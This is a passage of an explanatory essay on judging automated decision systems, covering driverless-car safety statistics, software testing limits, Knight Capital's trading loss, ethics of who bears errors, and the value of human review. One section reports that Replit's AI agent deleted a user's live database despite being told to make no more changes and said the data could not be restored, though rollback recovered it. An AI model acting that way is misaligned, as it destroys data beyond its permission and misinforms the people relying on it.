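A real fleet will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to prove that it was still safer than human drivers. For an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles. If the rate were only 5% below, it would have to drive 215 billion.

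The larger the advantage, the shorter the distance, but Kalra and Paddock's formula for these cases breaks down when deaths are few. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises it for relying on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from an exact formula. But for a fleet 80% safer than people, the approximation gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since the fleet would need 275 million even if nobody died. The exact limits are:

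| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

A fleet that really was 80% safer would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. Proving a large advantage therefore takes hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions.

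Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. It accumulated them much faster than a test fleet could, by carrying passengers. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures that IIHS cites.

At least two people have died in crashes that involved Waymo's cars. In one, a speeding Tesla ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passenger car hit them and drove off. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, though the second comes from an incident report that operators themselves file with the federal government.

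Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, lower than the national rate for human drivers, but the upper limit is 2.3, about twice the national rate. Leaving out both deaths because the Waymo wasn't at fault would lower the limit to 1.1, but the national rate also includes deaths in crashes that a blameless driver could not avoid. On the other hand, a death in a crash between several vehicles counts in full toward Waymo's rate, while the national rate spreads it over the miles that all the vehicles drove. The national rate also covers rural roads and motorways.

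So the deaths alone can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer. The 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, unless a rare software fault kills people in situations where a human driver would not.

### The limits of testing

Other industries demand much greater reliability than a car driver achieves. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that catastrophic failures in civil airliners occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

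Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out for NASA how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours:

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
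| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

Engineers can try to predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as they repair faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

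Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that seldom cause any. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

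A repair can also add a fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time. Waymo's mileage total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, including the August 2025 release that introduced the school-bus fault, so miles driven before an update are evidence about the new version only if the update did no harm.

A failure appears sooner when thousands of copies of a system are running, but if those copies are already deciding real cases, the first failure affects someone whose case is being decided.

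Many systems don't need this level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where people are known to fail quite often and a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. A trial might easily show that a machine fails less than once in a thousand times, even if it could never establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

Calculations based only on mileage ignore everything engineers knew before the first test drive, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose design reviews and track tests make engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is a fifth of the human one, and that otherwise it is twice the human one. Over 50 million miles, the chance of no deaths is about 90% for the safer car and 34% for the more dangerous one. If nobody dies, the probability that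 the car is the more dangerous kind falls from 10% to about 4%.

That is useful information from less than a fifth of 275 million miles, but it depends on the 10%, which came from the engineers' judgement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao and colleagues, uses a method intended to avoid optimistic assumptions of this kind, and reports that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list, one of the researchers who worked on this problem complained that people still claim great levels of safety from "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

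Another approach is to simulate a road on which other drivers do risky things more often than in real life, and then correct for this when counting crashes, as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* proposes (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If the simulation makes a sudden lane change 1,000 times as common as it really is, each crash resulting from such a lane change counts as one thousandth of a crash. This can greatly reduce the driving needed, but it can't find dangers that the simulation leaves out.

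### When a few losses make up most of the total

System B has only two sizes of loss. Real losses often range continuously from trivial to enormous, and in some fields the very large ones are common enough to make up most of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed.

Suppose that every error costs at least $100, and that the chance of its costing more than x dollars is:

(100/x)^1.1

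Half of all errors then cost less than $188, but the average error costs $1,100. Only about one error in 2,000 costs more than $100,000, yet these errors account for half of the total expected loss. Errors that cost more than $100 million account for a quarter of the total, though only about one error in 4 million is that large.

An organisation with 10,000 recorded errors would almost certainly have none of that last kind. Its average loss would look stable and would usually be much too low. A better estimate would require knowing the exponent accurately, because an exponent of 1.2 gives an average of $600 and one of 1.05 gives $2,100. If the exponent is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average at all. (No real loss is infinite, but then the average depends on the largest possible loss, which may be just as hard to know.)

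### Losses that end the activity

Even a correct average can mislead if a loss affects what the organisation can do afterwards. For example, suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets all their money on each of a series of coin tosses. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so each toss has an average gain of 5%. But one head and one tail turn the $100 into $150 and then $90. After ten heads and ten tails, the gambler has about $35.

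The average across many such gamblers would be about $265 after 20 tosses, because a few lucky ones win a great deal. About three-quarters of the gamblers would have lost money.

Some losses are large enough to put a firm out of business. A trading program might make $1 million in 99 months out of 100 and lose $50 million in the other. It would earn an average of $490,000 a month, and a large bank could sensibly run it for years. A firm with $20 million in capital that pays out its profits every month would close after the first bad month, and would have only a 55% chance of lasting five years.

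The firm's owners might run the program anyway, because they keep the profits and can lose no more than their $20 million. Lenders and customers would bear the other $30 million of the loss.

In *Skin in the Game* (2018), the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb compares a hundred people who each visit a casino once with one person who goes on a hundred days. If one of the hundred visitors loses everything, the others can still play, but a person who loses everything on day 28 can't play on the remaining days. Taleb argues that an average over many people therefore doesn't show what one person can expect over time, and that no benefit can offset a risk of ruin.

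The first part of the argument is sound, but the second would forbid too much. Driving to work carries some risk of death, and staying at home has risks too. A one-in-a-million daily risk adds up to about 1% over 30 years, and many people would accept that for a good enough reason. Anyone who accepts some risk of ruin is again weighing it against benefits. An analyst can also include ruin in the expected loss by counting everything the firm would have earned had it survived.

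Whether the average is a reasonable guide also depends on who would be ruined, a distinction that Taleb himself makes. A regulator who oversees a thousand independent firms is like someone watching a hundred gamblers, and can reasonably use the average if other firms can take over a failed one's business. The average is no longer a reasonable guide if all thousand firms use the same software and can fail on the same day.

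### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, set out what happened in an order. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) concerns a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its code included an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

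In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work because Knight did not require a second person to review it.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

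The eighth server then received customers' orders with the reused flag, which switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, the old function kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this switched on Power Peg there too.

By the time Knight stopped the program, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost about $2.2 million for each of the 212 orders. A count of 212 errors would hardly have stood out at a firm involved in about 10% of all trading in listed American shares.

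Knight's earlier losses were a poor guide to this one. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, about one-sixtieth of the later loss. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders.

The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight's losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO in July 2013. The market as a whole lost less than Knight did, because some of the traders on the other side of its trades got better prices than they otherwise would have.

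The speed of automation made the mistake far more expensive, because a person at a keyboard could not have made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. But the mistake was ordinary, and an automatic limit could have contained it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

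A cap on losses also reduces the evidence an organisation needs. If an automatic stop limited system B's worst loss to $100,000, its disasters would cost an average of $1 a decision instead of $500, and its total expected loss would be $1.50, less than A's. B would remain cheaper as long as disasters happened less than once in about 67,000 decisions. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 200,000 decisions without a disaster, compared with 100 million without the cap. The stop would have to work even when the rest of the software failed, so it should be simple, separate from that software, and tested.

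### An AI agent and a live database

An organisation can also limit the damage from a disaster by making it reversible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which could write and run code by itself. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. According to the agent's output, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

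Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. That is a better safeguard than an instruction, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it. Lemkin lost time and some confidence in the product, but without the backup he could have lost the records for good.

One widely reported case can't show how often agents do this. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of AI incidents mixes together how often harm occurs, how much people use the systems and how likely anyone is to report the harm. They add that databases built from news stories contain too many dramatic events and too few slow or diffuse harms.

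### Human disasters and the cost of waiting

People cause disasters too, so a fair comparison has to include the worst human errors as well as the worst automated ones. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its live database by mistake, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data because several of its backup methods had failed. In 1995, the unauthorised bets of one trader, Nick Leeson, cost Barings Bank more than £800 million and destroyed it. Leeson hid his losses for more than two years, which gave the bank many chances to catch him, whereas Knight had less than an hour to catch its error.

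Refusing to automate until a system is nearly perfect also has a cost, because people go on making their usual mistakes in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that cost for driverless cars in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures they compared:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
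|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | about 90% safer |
| Year when the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

On these assumptions, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Early introduction saved more lives than waiting in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

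That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 500 came from the same model. RAND says the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will become safer. Users supply those figures, and the model calculates the consequences. An important assumption is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could learn as much from simulation and small test fleets, waiting would do less harm. The dates are also outdated, since all of Waymo's driverless miles so far are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

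(Kalra's husband was the president of a driverless vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.)

The early scenario also assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. Confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra co-wrote. She acknowledged the difficulty, and RAND's article says there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given level of safety.

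Introducing the cars gradually would limit the damage from a wrong guess about their safety. Suppose cars that everyone believed to be 10% safer were in fact 10% more dangerous. If they drove 1% of American miles, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year, compared with more than 37,000 US road deaths in 2016. They would cover about 33 billion miles a year, so regulators could probably detect the mistake within two years and take the cars off the road.

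A bad update to cars that drive 80% of all miles could kill many more people before anyone stopped it. Average safety rates like the model's don't show that risk. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

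Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and what it achieves. Twenty more years of human driving would be a great deal of harm to accept for the last few percentage points of safety. Knight could have had a second technician check eight servers before the market opened, at almost no cost.

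## What is owed to the people the system gets wrong

Replacing the doctors in the imaginary screening programme corrects 24,000 errors and creates 4,000 new ones. Suppose the other premises hold: each error does the same harm, the comparison was fair, and the system will not fail disastrously. The total harm then falls, but any of the 4,000 patients can still say that a doctor would have read their scan correctly. It does not help them that six other people did better for each one who did worse.

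### Victims with names

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation, but few of them would react to news that a shortage of tax revenue will make hospitals slightly worse and cause some extra deaths. The girl is an identified life, while the hospital patients are statistical lives, because some are expected to die but no one knows which ones.

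After an organisation automates its decisions, most of the people who benefit cannot be identified. A woman whose cancer the software found cannot know that a doctor would have missed it, but a woman whom the software wrongly cleared will probably find out, and a reporter can print her name. Public discussion will therefore tend to overstate the harm from a system already in use. Before the launch, people can instead understate the harm, because the future victims cannot be identified either, and a manager can approve a 1% error rate without picturing anybody.

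Schelling was describing how people react. A death is just as bad when nobody could have predicted who would die, so one method's having identifiable victims is a poor reason to prefer the other. It is harder to say whether those victims still have a valid complaint if the method that harmed them causes fewer deaths in total.

### Prospects or losses

Contractualism is the view that an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't add them up, so a slight convenience for a million people can't outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about how to compare objections when nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

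Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), imagines a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise does nothing, so about 1,000 children would die. Frick judges the choice by each child's prospects before anyone is vaccinated. A parent who cared only about their own child could well choose the riskier vaccine, and if every parent would, no child has a reasonable objection to it.

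Sophia Reibetanz had defended the opposite view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argued that if we know a principle will harm somebody, that person has an objection based on the full harm, even though nobody can name them yet. On this view, choosing the riskier vaccine is wrong, because death is a greater loss than the disability.

Judging by losses seems to forbid too much. It would rule out air travel, because a plane will almost certainly kill somebody on the ground eventually, and no single passenger's convenience matters as much as a life. But judging by prospects makes what is acceptable depend on what people know. Suppose a laboratory has worked out which 1,000 children the vaccine will fail and sealed their names in an envelope. While the envelope stays shut, each child's risk is one in 1,000 as far as anybody knows, and the vaccine is acceptable. Once somebody opens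 it, those children can object, although the same children would die either way. An organisation could therefore keep defending its errors on the grounds that each person's risk was low by never finding out whom they harm, so this defence should be available only to organisations that have tried to find out.

The two views are closer on the screening programme than the vaccine example suggests. Doctors miss cancers too, so some patients will have the gravest possible objection whichever method the programme chooses. When the strongest objections on each side are equally serious, Scanlon allows the choice to depend on how many people are harmed, which favours the machine because it harms fewer patients.

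The disagreement matters more when the gains and losses are of different kinds. Suppose automation saves each taxpayer a few pounds but sends a few innocent people to prison. On Reibetanz's view, no number of taxpayers is enough to justify it. On Frick's view, whether it is justified depends on how small each person's risk is and what that person gets in return.

### When the same people lose each time

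A defence based on prospects works only if people share the risk. Imagine two systems that each make ten decisions about every one of 100,000 people and get 1% of the decisions wrong:

| | Errors fall at random | Errors always fall on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| People with no errors | about 90,400 | 99,000 |
| People with one error | about 9,100 | 0 |
| People with two to nine errors | about 430 | 0 |
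| People with ten errors | practically none | 1,000 |
| Total errors | about 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose staff used to get 3% of these decisions wrong, at random. The first system cuts everybody's risk to 1%, so everybody has a reason to accept it. The second removes the risk for 99,000 people and raises it to 100% for the other 1,000. After a few decisions, those 1,000 people know who they are, and the average error rate no longer describes their prospects.

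Real errors tend to bunch in this way because the cause of an error often stays with the person. One driver's car in Roseville set off false alerts at least six times, and a bank customer wrongly scored by a shared model will be refused by every bank that uses it. An operator has to count errors per person, because an error rate alone can't distinguish between the two systems in the table.

The gains also have to reach the people who bear the risk, which they do in cancer screening but not in the recovery of benefit debts.

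Frick adds a condition he calls the decomposition test. When a policy has several stages, each stage must be justifiable to each person at the time somebody carries it out. He uses the test to rule out a lottery that would select children for lethal medical experiments, even if the research gave every child a better chance of survival before the draw, because the experimenter would be dealing with a particular child who is about to die. An agency that discovers it has wrongly stopped someone's benefit is also dealing with a particular person. It can't justify refusing to correct the mistake by pointing to the low risk of error, even if that low risk justified using the system.

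### Rules made for most cases

American courts face the same dispute when they decide how much checking an agency owes people before it acts against them. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and doctors' reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could ask for a hearing afterwards and would receive all the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

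In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Eldridge's claim by six votes to two. The majority told courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not in the rare exceptions, should shape procedure.

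Powell's reasons went beyond saving the state money. He noted that a welfare programme has limited resources, so protecting people who are probably ineligible may leave less money for those who are eligible. He also said that financial cost alone can't settle the matter. Both points are reasonable, and any agency that decides two million cases has to design its procedure around the typical case.

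The weak part of the opinion is its treatment of the loss. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had required a hearing before welfare payments stop, but Powell thought a disabled worker's need was likely to be smaller than a welfare recipient's. Yet a final decision after a hearing took more than a year, and in 1965 half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in savings. Justice William Brennan's dissent described harm that back payments would not have undone. He wrote that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

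*Mathews* can support more protection as well as less, because the size of the individual's loss is one factor a court must weigh. But it sets no fixed minimum of protection for people whose cases are rare.

### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives each person a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

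The word "solely" could let a lender avoid the rule by having a clerk approve whatever a computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Companies would then be able to rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, kept the right to contest a decision. Britain had already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation offers similar safeguards,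 with tighter limits for decisions using sensitive data.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a person make the decision. He finds that none of the possible justifications, including accuracy, the chance to take part and the need for reasons, supports such a right in every case. People can be less accurate than machines, and their true reasons may be just as hard to discover. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome.

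Huq is right that a human decision does little for someone if the human is more likely than the system to be wrong. But calibration is an average. A perfectly calibrated system can still group a man with an unusual history with 99 people he doesn't resemble, so a right to calibration doesn't help the exceptions much. He needs a way to get the missing fact considered, and Article 22's right to contest a decision comes closer to providing that than its right to avoid automation.

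### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after a face match linked her to bank fraud in and around Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never been to the state. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that police in neighbouring West Fargo had used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from the internet. The software returned a possible suspect who resembled Lipps. West Fargo's detectives decided they lacked the evidence to charge anybody, but they passed the result to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps two weeks later.

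MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives misunderstood the search result. West Fargo police had searched using the photo on a fake identity card, and the detectives wrongly assumed that they had also submitted the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, pointed out that the photo on a fake card need not show the person carrying it. Lipps could therefore have looked like the woman on the card, as the software indicated, and still have been the wrong suspect.

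People turned the software's lead into a warrant, so it is misleading to blame the whole case on a machine's error. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps' lawsuit alleges that the woman in the surveillance footage differed from her in build, facial features and tattoos, and that the detective didn't investigate properly before requesting the warrant. The charges were eventually dismissed because bank records placed her in Tennessee. By the time she left jail on Christmas Eve, she had lost her home and her car.

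Fargo disputes much of this. It denies breaking the law and says its investigators used other methods alongside facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. But it admits it had no written policy on facial recognition and gave its officers no in-house training.

The length of her detention also had more than one cause. The lawsuit itself says she was held in Tennessee for months while authorities there resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. The roughly two months she spent in North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond, are easier to blame on the false lead.

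The same lead had reached two police departments. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports the lawsuit's claim that a West Fargo investigator considered Lipps as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports the lawsuit's further claim that West Fargo's rules forbid officers to rely on a face match alone. The departments were investigating different incidents, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests the outcome depended more on the procedure than on the software.

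A low error rate would not have answered Lipps' complaint. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one unrelated photo in 100 million. A search of 3 billion photos would still return about 30 wrong people. The search might still be worth running, since 30 names are far easier to investigate than a whole country, but a match is almost no evidence that any one of the 30 committed the crime. By the time the police asked for a warrant, they had only one woman to investigate and could check her movements.

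Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study police use of AI, write in Salon that people treat the probabilities these systems produce as certainties. A face match or a plate reader alert can be enough to justify a phone call but not an arrest.

### When checking pays

Checking every case costs money, so an organisation needs to know when it is worthwhile. Mateos-Garcia's Robohub article extends his accuracy condition to cover this. As before, let a be the share of the machine's decisions that are right, r the reward for a right decision and p the penalty for a wrong one. Let k be the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and c the cost of review per decision. The expected value of a reviewed decision is:

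a × r + (1 − a) × k × r − (1 − a) × (1 − k) × p − c

The first term covers decisions that were right from the start. The second covers errors that the reviewer corrects, which now earn the reward, and the third covers errors that get through. Without review, the value is a × r − (1 − a) × p. Subtracting this from the expression above leaves:

(1 − a) × k × (r + p) − c

Review is therefore worthwhile when (1 − a) × k × (r + p) is greater than c. One line of the published derivation mistakenly uses k instead of 1 − k in the penalty term, but the final condition is correct. Mateos-Garcia defines k as the share of decisions that somebody checks, which equals the share of errors caught only if the checker never misses one.

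If turning a wrong decision into a right one is worth £2,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors, the most that a review can cost is:

| Share of machine decisions that are right | Highest worthwhile cost per review |
|---|---|
| 90% | £100 |
| 99% | £10 |
| 99.9% | £1 |

If checks are justified only by the number of errors they catch, the case for checking a system weakens as it becomes more accurate. Each person it gets wrong would still lose just as much as before, but would have less protection because such errors are rarer.

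When the harm is severe, even a rare error can justify an expensive check. Suppose that jailing the wrong person for two months does $100,000 of harm, and that a day of checking costs $500 and would expose nine in ten false leads. Checking before asking for a warrant is then worth the cost if at least one lead in 180 is false. In a case like Lipps', protecting the individual therefore doesn't conflict with getting a better overall result.

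The condition assumes that reviewers never spoil a right decision. If they wrongly reverse a share w of the right ones, review pays only when:

[(1 − a) × k − a × w] × (r + p) > c

In the earlier example of broken legs, the reviewer corrected 28 of 200 errors (k = 14%) but reversed 72 of 800 right answers (w = 9%), so review did harm even if it was free. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a reviewer catches half its errors, the reviewer must reverse fewer than about one in 200 right answers for review to reduce errors.

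### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Governments often assume that k is high. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee public algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Green concludes that most research finds people unable to do this oversight reliably. As a result, Green argues, the policies do harm by making it acceptable to adopt faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the junior officials who were supposed to catch the mistakes.

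He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win public approval before it starts. This would be slow, and excessive for trivial decisions. But for decisions about benefits or liberty, it would put the burden of proof on the party that can gather the evidence.

A more selective approach is to show people the machine's answer only when it is likely to help. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

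The clinicians did their first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 of them saw all the AI's predictions. The remaining 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" wherever its prediction was wrong, and had to confirm that they understood this message to mean nothing either way. To imitate an imperfect filter, Jabbour and colleagues also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld. The results for the conditions in question were:

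| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives, as a share of conditions the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives, as a share of conditions the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing a wrong prediction made clinicians less accurate, although reviewers are supposed to catch such errors. Withholding the prediction removed the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean the patient didn't have the condition, despite the warning. Jabbour and colleagues note that leaving this illness untreated may be worse than treating it needlessly.

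The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, though the rise in false negatives probably isn't. The clinicians always worked without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of any difference from that baseline, but not the difference between the two AI groups, which Jabbour and colleagues assigned at random. The filter was better than a real one could be, because it used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide. Clinicians who had used such tools before recovered all of the lost accuracy, but that comparison was exploratory, and those clinicians also differed from the others in age and training.

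If a system passes its difficult cases to people, its operator can't assume that those people will do as well as they would without it.

Reviewers also differ in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research in which nearly 4,000 people took a face-recognition test. The highest scorers' answers were closest to those of facial-recognition software, and David Dobolyi, who led the work, said that an average person may be no better than a given model. He suggests measuring reviewers' performance, as one would with software. The measurement should include whether they catch the software's mistakes, because an excellent reviewer who finds the same faces confusing adds little.

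Catching an error helps only if someone acts on it. In October 2025, a camera system near Baltimore flagged a teenager's bag of crisps as a gun, and officers with weapons drawn handcuffed him. The school's principal wrote to parents that security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but that the principal had also reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support.

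### Errors that nobody appeals

Appeals are a cheaper way to find exceptions because the people affected do the first round of checking. If a machine is right in 99% of cases but 40% of the people who appeal have been wronged, a hearing that corrects half of those errors is worth up to £400 on the figures above, while a routine review is worth £10. The person appealing also knows facts that the file lacks, such as a broken leg or a second job that ended in March.

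But an appeals office sees only the errors that people bring to it. If s is the share of wronged people who appeal and h is the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

number of errors = successful appeals by wronged people/(s × h)

An agency that reports 100 such successes could have made very different numbers of errors:

| Wronged people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
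| 50% | 80% | 250 |
| 10% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 20,000 |

People may not appeal because they don't know a computer decided their case, can't tell the answer was wrong or don't have the time. Robodebt made appealing harder by requiring recipients to disprove debts from years earlier. Hardly anybody appeals against an error in their favour, and a patient whom the software wrongly cleared has no reason to appeal until she falls ill. The people with the fewest resources are likely to be the least able to appeal and the worst hurt by a mistake.

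In *Mathews*, the parties cited reversal rates ranging from 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3% overall. The higher rate covers people with unusually good reasons to keep appealing, while the lower one in effect counts the decision as correct for everyone who gave up. Powell added that recipients could submit new evidence, and that 30% to 40% of the appealed cases involved a new medical examination, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first decision had been unreasonable.

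A random audit avoids most of these problems. If an agency investigates 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 20 errors, it can estimate that about 2% of all its decisions are wrong, whether or not the people affected complained. Michigan reviewed MiDAS's fraud cases itself and found out how many of the findings it couldn't support.

### Giving up on a machine after a mistake

People may also reject a good system because they have seen it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do on the course. Participants could bet on a statistical model or on human judgment. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how accurate they were were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost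 confidence faster in a model than in a person who made similar or larger mistakes.

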